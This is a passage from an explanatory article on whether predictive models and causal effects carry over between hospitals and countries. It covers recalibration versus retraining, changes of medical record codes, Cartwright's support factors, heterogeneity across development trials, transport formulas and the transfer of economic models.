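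Children normally have less creatinine than adults because they have less muscle. The average level at the children's hospital was about 40% to 50% lower than in the main databases (comparing averages of logarithms). Models built on causes handle a change in the outcome's baseline badly, but a few dozen local patients are enough to estimate the change roughly. This may partly explain why data from so few local patients could match the outside data.

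The comparison measures the value of outside data as a whole, so it does not show how much the anchor penalty still contributes after local adjustment. Londschien and colleagues report that a large pretrained model for intensive care also helped as much as data from several thousand local patients. For that model, quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. A hospital with only a few dozen labelled patients could also try a general pretrained model such as TabPFN, which did well with small local samples in the anaemia study.

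### When the record system changes

All these comparisons rely on the work of earlier researchers, who matched the variables in the nine databases before any training so that a heart rate from Amsterdam and one from Boston were in the same column. The change of record system that Nastl and Hardt mention shows what can happen without this matching, even within one hospital.

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that stored its intensive-care records. The new system used different codes for the same measurements, so the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used records of 21,877 stays to predict which patients would die in intensive care. They trained two versions of each model, one on the 181 original codes and one on 68 clinical concepts, into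 which experts had grouped the codes by meaning. They retrained both versions each year on all earlier data. The models included LSTM and GRU-D, which are neural networks for data that arrive over time.

| Model | Average AUC, original codes | Average AUC, grouped codes | Largest fall in AUC, original codes | Largest fall in AUC, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
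| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping also helped predict which patients would stay longer than three days, reducing the random forest's largest drop in AUC from 0.10 to 0.03.

Most models that used the original codes did not recover quickly, even with yearly retraining. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data. Until then, the training data probably consisted mostly of old records, which contained no information about what the new codes meant. A person who knows that items 211 and 220045 are both heart rate can solve this part of the problem without data from new patients.

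This is a limited kind of causal knowledge. It identifies what changed (how the hospital stored a measurement) and what did not (the patient's heart and its relationship to the risk of death). Nobody has to decide whether heart rate causes death, and the grouped model keeps both causes and symptoms. The groups have to be made by hand, though, and another record system would need its own. Nestor and colleagues also tried grouping codes automatically from their written descriptions. This helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat, but the random forest and LSTM still did not recover.

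### Recalibration and retraining

The simplest local remedy is recalibration, which corrects a model's probabilities without changing how it combines the features. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common version is

log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b · log(p_old / (1 − p_old))

Here p_old is the old model's probability and p_new is the corrected one. A developer estimates only two numbers, a and b, from local cases. Changing a raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and changing b makes the predictions more or less extreme.

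Recalibration is useful when a model still ranks patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities. Nestor and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney injury in which several types of model mostly kept their ability to rank patients while their probabilities became less accurate. Recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking, because patients stay in the same order when b is positive.

*External validation of the Toronto hepatocellular carcinoma risk index* shows the opposite pattern. It tested a Canadian index of liver-cancer risk on 2,491 Swedish patients with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). The predicted risks agreed well with the observed ones, but the index ranked patients correctly only 69% of the time. Recalibration would therefore help little, and better ranking would require new features or different weights.

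The linear example can show when a simple correction is better than a stable model. The correction subtracts the old model's average error on the local cases from its predictions. The following comparison, which is not in Kostin and colleagues' paper, uses two new countries. In the first, the baselines of the two causes and of the symptom X₃ all rise by 3. In the second, the baselines stay the same, but X₃ is no longer related to the outcome, as if a faulty device recorded random values with the usual spread. The table gives the average squared error, assuming that all variables are normally distributed.

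| Model | Baselines rise, 8 local cases | Baselines rise, 100 local cases | X₃ is useless, 8 local cases | X₃ is useless, 100 local cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, unchanged | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| All features, corrected | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| All features, retrained locally | 1.13 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 0.53 |
| Stable model, unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When only baselines change, the corrected model beats the stable one with as few as three local cases, however large the change. The corrected model keeps the information in X₃ and removes the constant error. Kostin and colleagues use this kind of shift to show the benefit of stable models, so comparing stable models only with ordinary training makes causal knowledge look more useful than it is.

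When X₃ becomes useless, the correction doesn't help because the old model's average error is already zero. The stable model is clearly the best choice with 8 local cases and still slightly ahead with 100. Causal knowledge is therefore most valuable when local cases are scarce and the change affects more than a baseline. A developer who doesn't know which kind of change has occurred could add the corrected model to the candidates and estimate the correction from separate local cases.

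Retraining needs more data, but it can also repair a poor ranking. TriNetX's *Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S* summarises a JHEP Reports study of LIRIC, a model that predicts liver cancer 6 to 36 months before diagnosis. The researchers trained LIRIC on records from 64 American healthcare organisations. Its AUC was 0.93 in the United States, but 0.84 when they applied it unchanged to records from Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan. Retraining it on records from those countries raised its AUC to 0.92, and models trained only on the non-American records reached 0.94.

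AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a single recalibration for all five countries would not have reversed the fall to 0.84. Separate recalibrations might have helped if the AUC was calculated on patients pooled from all five, because the model may overestimate risk in some countries and underestimate it in others. The pooled figures also do not show whether retraining helped in each country.

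TriNetX, which sells access to the network that supplied the data, argues in its article that such networks make retraining possible. The article's author, the company's chief operating officer, also co-authored Jia, Gu and colleagues' earlier paper on the model, *LIRIC predicts Hepatocellular Carcinoma risk in the diverse U.S. population*. The AUCs themselves fit the intensive-care results. The non-American records included 5,992 patients with liver cancer and more than a million without it, and with that much data, models trained without any American records did at least as well as the retrained one.

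## Whether causal effects themselves carry over between countries

The case for causal predictors assumes that a cause acts the same way in the old country and the new one. A drop in a model's accuracy is only indirect evidence against this assumption, because accuracy can also fall when a variable is missing or the outcome's baseline changes. Field experiments test the assumption more directly. Researchers change one suspected cause for a randomly chosen part of a group, compare the outcomes with those of the rest, and repeat the experiment elsewhere.

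Class size in American schools is a well-known case. From 1985 to 1989, Tennessee ran Project STAR, an experiment in 79 schools. It randomly assigned young children and their teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with an aide. Von Hippel and Wagner report in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?* that small classes raised reading and maths scores by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations. In 1996, California passed a law that cut classes in the same grades from 30 pupils to 20, but test scores did not rise.

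California's cut was about as deep as Tennessee's in proportion. An earlier review of class-size research, which von Hippel and Wagner describe, estimated the gain in standard deviations as

0.45 · ln(old class size / new class size)

This gives 0.19 for Tennessee's cut from 23 pupils to 15 and 0.18 for California's. Researchers later estimated that smaller classes alone had raised Californian scores by 0.1, but that an influx of new and underqualified teachers cancelled the gain. So the effect of class size may have been about half as large in California. The comparison is rough because California did not run a randomised experiment, and its pupils and tests were different.

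Florida also spent billions of dollars on smaller classes without raising scores, and inexperienced teachers do not seem to have been the reason. Tennessee itself gave its 17 poorest districts money for smaller classes. Von Hippel and Wagner found no evidence that scores rose there, but they also doubt that the districts actually reduced class sizes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of class size.

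### Cartwright's argument

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Will Your Policy Work?*, argues that California needed a causal model of its own schools more than another experiment. The law passed in spring and took effect that autumn, so the state quickly had to find 18,400 more teachers and as many classrooms. Tennessee had enough of both for its experiment. Cartwright calls such conditions support factors and compares them to the ingredients of a pancake, because leaving one out can prevent the whole effect instead of reducing it proportionally.

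Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, puts the argument in an equation for each person u:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u) · X(u) + W(u)

X is the policy, a is a baseline and W is the contribution of other causes. The policy's effect on a person, b, depends on that person's support factors. A trial compares a group with X = 1 to a group with X = 0. Random assignment makes a and W equal on average in the two groups, so they cancel, and the difference in average outcomes estimates the average of b. That average will be the same in a new country if the equation holds there too and every combination of support factors is as common there as in the trial. Cartwright argues that if either condition fails, the averages would match only by accident.

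This standard is easier to meet than the one for a prediction model. If a new country differs only in *a*, the trial's result carries over, but a model that predicts *Y* will be wrong by the difference in *a*.

Cartwright also doubts that countries usually share the equation itself. Causal regularities depend on local arrangements, such as institutions, habits and technology, just as the effect of pressing a toaster's lever depends on the parts inside. A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, appeared to reduce malnutrition, so the World Bank funded a similar one in Bangladesh. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in the programme's areas as elsewhere, although mothers and other caregivers there had learned more about feeding children. The programme's effect on knowledge seems to have carried over to Bangladesh, but not the effect of that knowledge on nutrition.

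A policy can also destroy its own support factors. *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness* (Thompson, 2009) gives California as an example. An experiment in 79 schools hardly affects a state's supply of teachers, but a law covering every school does, so even a perfect description of California's teachers before the law would have been misleading.

### True variation and sampling error

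A few famous failures do not show how much effects usually vary. Estimates from repeated trials would differ even if the true effect were identical everywhere, because each trial includes a limited number of people. If σ² is the variance from this sampling error and τ² is the variance of the true effects, the estimates have a variance of σ² + τ². The share that comes from true differences is

I² = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

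Suppose that a training course raises weekly wages by $2 on average across countries, that the true effects have a standard deviation of $3, and that sampling error adds a standard deviation of $4. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $5, and I², the share of their variance that comes from true differences between countries, is 9/25, or 36%. If a trial in one country finds a gain of $12, much of that is probably luck. The best guess for that country is the average plus 36% of the difference from it, or 2 + 0.36 × 10 = $5.60. Larger trials would remove the sampling error but not the true variation. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the course would still lower wages in about a quarter of countries.

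In the slides *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) applied this kind of model to 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, 474 of them randomised trials. Only 9% of the variation between results was sampling error. For a typical combination of programme and outcome, a prediction from the existing studies would get the sign of a similar study's effect right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. According to the summary in *Generalisability*, the figure in the published version is 61%, and the typical error in the size of the effect is about 249%.

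Earlier trials can still help predict whether an effect will be positive or negative when I² is high. Conditional cash transfers pay families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school. For their effect on enrolment, I² was 96%, but Vivalt could still predict the sign correctly at least 90% of the time, because the true effect differs in size between studies but is nearly always positive. For microfinance and financial literacy training, predictions were barely better than chance for most outcomes. If the average effect is close to zero, small differences are enough to change its sign, so a wrong prediction may matter less.

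These figures measure variation between studies, not specifically between countries. Programmes with the same name can differ in design, and their comparison groups can receive different services. Cartwright mentions programmes that work in American trials and fail in British ones because the British comparison group already has better social services. In the published article of the same name, Vivalt (2020) found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. In the slides, results did not vary noticeably more in sets of studies that covered more countries, although with 47 sets the test could easily have missed a difference.

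Selective publication can also make it look as if an effect fails to transfer. *Generalisability* describes DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of nudges, which are small changes meant to influence people's choices. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American "nudge units". DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Vivalt thinks this kind of bias is unlikely to explain the variation between development studies.

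### Microcredit in seven countries

Comparing similar experiments with data on individual households gives a better idea of why effects vary. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2015) combined seven randomised experiments that gave people in different countries access to small loans. Its hierarchical model pulls each country's estimate towards the average, as in the wage example, and pulls noisier estimates further.

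The average effect was probably positive but small, and Meager could not rule out a negative one. A simpler analysis assuming the same effect everywhere would have produced misleading statistically significant results for two of the six outcomes. Almost all the variation in effects between experiments came from the 27% of households that already had a business before the loans became available. For the other 73%, the effect was much the same across experiments. *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020) reports that Meager's later work found negligible effects on profits and consumption below the 75th percentile in all the settings.

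A country with more business owners might respond differently to microcredit. A survey could count them in advance, but that may not be enough to predict the response, because microcredit's effect on business owners differed between the experiments.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, set out when researchers may carry an experimental result over to a population where they can only observe people. Using the selection diagrams described earlier, their method determines whether the transfer is possible and what data it needs before anyone collects any. Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, extends this to any such diagram. In the simplest case, the effect differs between countries only because some measured characteristics z are more common in one than in the other. Then

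effect in new country = Σ (effect in old country among people with z) · P_new(z)

where the sum is over all values of z, and P_new(z) is how common each value is in the new country.

In a hypothetical trial in country A, access to loans raises monthly profits by $20 for households that already have a business and has no effect on profits for other households.

| Households | Effect in country A | Share in country A | Share in country B |
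|---|---|---|---|
| Already have a business | $20 | 30% | 60% |
| No business | $0 | 70% | 40% |
| Average effect | | $6 | $12 (predicted) |

The average in A is 0.3 × 20 = $6, and the formula predicts 0.6 × 20 = $12 for B. This prediction requires only a household survey in B, not a trial.

Now suppose loans help only the business owners who live near a market, and those owners gain $25. In A, 80% of owners live near one, so the average gain among owners is $20. In B only 20% do, so the average gain among owners is $5 and the true effect for the whole country is 0.6 × 5 = $3. If nobody recorded distance to a market, the formula still predicts $12, which is further from the truth than the $6 from copying A's result.

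A larger trial in A would not reveal the mistake, because $20 is the correct average for A's business owners. If A's researchers and B's survey had both recorded distance to a market, the formula would give the correct answer, 0.6 × 0.2 × 25 = $3. Without those data, nobody could tell whether the error came from this missing variable or from a real change in how loans work. The benefit-rules example has the same ambiguity.

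The formula and Cartwright's argument are therefore compatible. In both, the average effect depends on how common the support factors are, and the formula corrects for differences in the factors that have been measured. They differ mainly in how much they assume researchers know. Joyce and Cartwright (2018), in *Meeting Our Standards for Educational Justice*, think that no rigorous procedure can identify everything that matters in a particular school, so teachers have to combine research with local knowledge and judgment.

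### A fertility effect in more than 100 censuses

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, examined what researchers would need to measure. They used a natural experiment. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, and the children's sex is largely a matter of chance, which takes the place of random assignment. They estimated the effect of having two children of the same sex on whether the mother had another child and on whether she worked. Using census data from around the world since 1960, they repeated the analysis for more than 100 combinations of country and year.

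The effects varied considerably. Dehejia and colleagues then treated each census in turn as the new place and predicted its effect from the other censuses. Characteristics of individual women, such as age, reduced the prediction errors somewhat, but characteristics of the country and year reduced them more. They point out that the same individual characteristic can mean different things in different places. For example, a 35-year-old woman in a poor country may respond differently from one in a rich country.

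The formula requires the old data to include people with every relevant value of z, which is a serious problem for anyone with only one trial. A trial in one country can include people of many ages, but it has only one national income level and one set of laws. It therefore cannot show how the effect depends on national income or laws, however many people take part.

Data from more countries help only if researchers use them selectively. In the 2015 version of the paper, prediction errors steadily approached zero as evidence accumulated when the researchers chose the best-matching census for each new place, but not when they extrapolated from all the evidence. Even with the best match, the remaining errors were meaningful compared with the size of the effect. Dehejia and colleagues acknowledge that the natural experiment is imperfect on a global scale. They regard it as a hard test because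 decisions about having children also depend on culture, and other effects may carry over better.

### Economic models and flexible algorithms

Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning now predicts bargaining outcomes, risky choices and people's future wages better than classic economic models do. Some economists nevertheless expect economic models to work better in new settings because these models capture general regularities. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this with 44 groups of people from 14 papers, including 30 groups from one study of 30 countries. Participants had said what guaranteed sum of money they considered as good as a given lottery.

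The study compared two economic models with two flexible algorithms. Expected utility theory describes attitudes to risk with one number. Cumulative prospect theory uses four, and allows for people giving too much or too little weight to a probability. One of the algorithms was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

When trained and tested on the same group, the algorithms had smaller errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's. The researchers then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the smallest error any of the models could achieve when fitted to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so both sometimes transferred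 almost perfectly, but when they transferred badly, the random forest did much worse.

The reason appears to be that different experiments used different lotteries. Suppose a group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. In its simplest form, expected utility theory assumes that a sum c is worth c^k to people, so

3^k = ½ · 10^k

and k is about 0.58. A decision tree trained on the same answer just learns to predict $3. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But for a new lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, the economic model solves

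c^k = 0.1 · 20^k + 0.9 · 10^k

and predicts just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize.

The 30-country study allowed a test of this explanation, because 29 of its groups saw the same 27 lotteries and the other group saw 23 of them. On these data, the economic models and the algorithms had indistinguishable ranges of transfer errors. The economic models' advantage therefore came from predicting choices in unfamiliar lotteries (covariate shift). They did no better when the lotteries stayed the same and only people's responses differed between countries (concept shift). If the same is true elsewhere, this kind of structure would not fix most of the large losses between American states.

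The result also shows that a model can predict from causes and still fail on unfamiliar lotteries, as the random forest did. All the models used the same three features: the two prizes and the probability of the larger one. The experimenters set these, so all three are causes of the answer. The economic models did better because they also assumed a shape for the relationship between the features and the answer. That structure need not be causal, since it can help even if nobody thinks the way the theory describes.

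Andrews and colleagues also provide a way to forecast how well a model will transfer, provided that the new place is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. With n places, of which r are used for training at a time, the range from the lowest to the highest observed result covers the result in a new place with a probability of at least

2(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

For 44 groups and one training group, this is 91%. For the anaemia study, which has 240 transfers between 16 countries, it is only 76% for a transfer to a seventeenth country. The true probability may be higher, but it could be lower if countries with surveys differ from those without.

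Results from other recent studies are mixed on how well economic structure carries over. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, fitted interpretable models to the choices of AI language models in seven standard economic problems. The fitted models were substantially less accurate on a new problem, even one with an equivalent structure. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, had more success combining an economic model of option prices with a neural network. They trained the network on artificial data from the economic model, then adjusted it with real prices. It predicted better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data, especially when samples were small, markets were unstable, or the economic model was not too far wrong.
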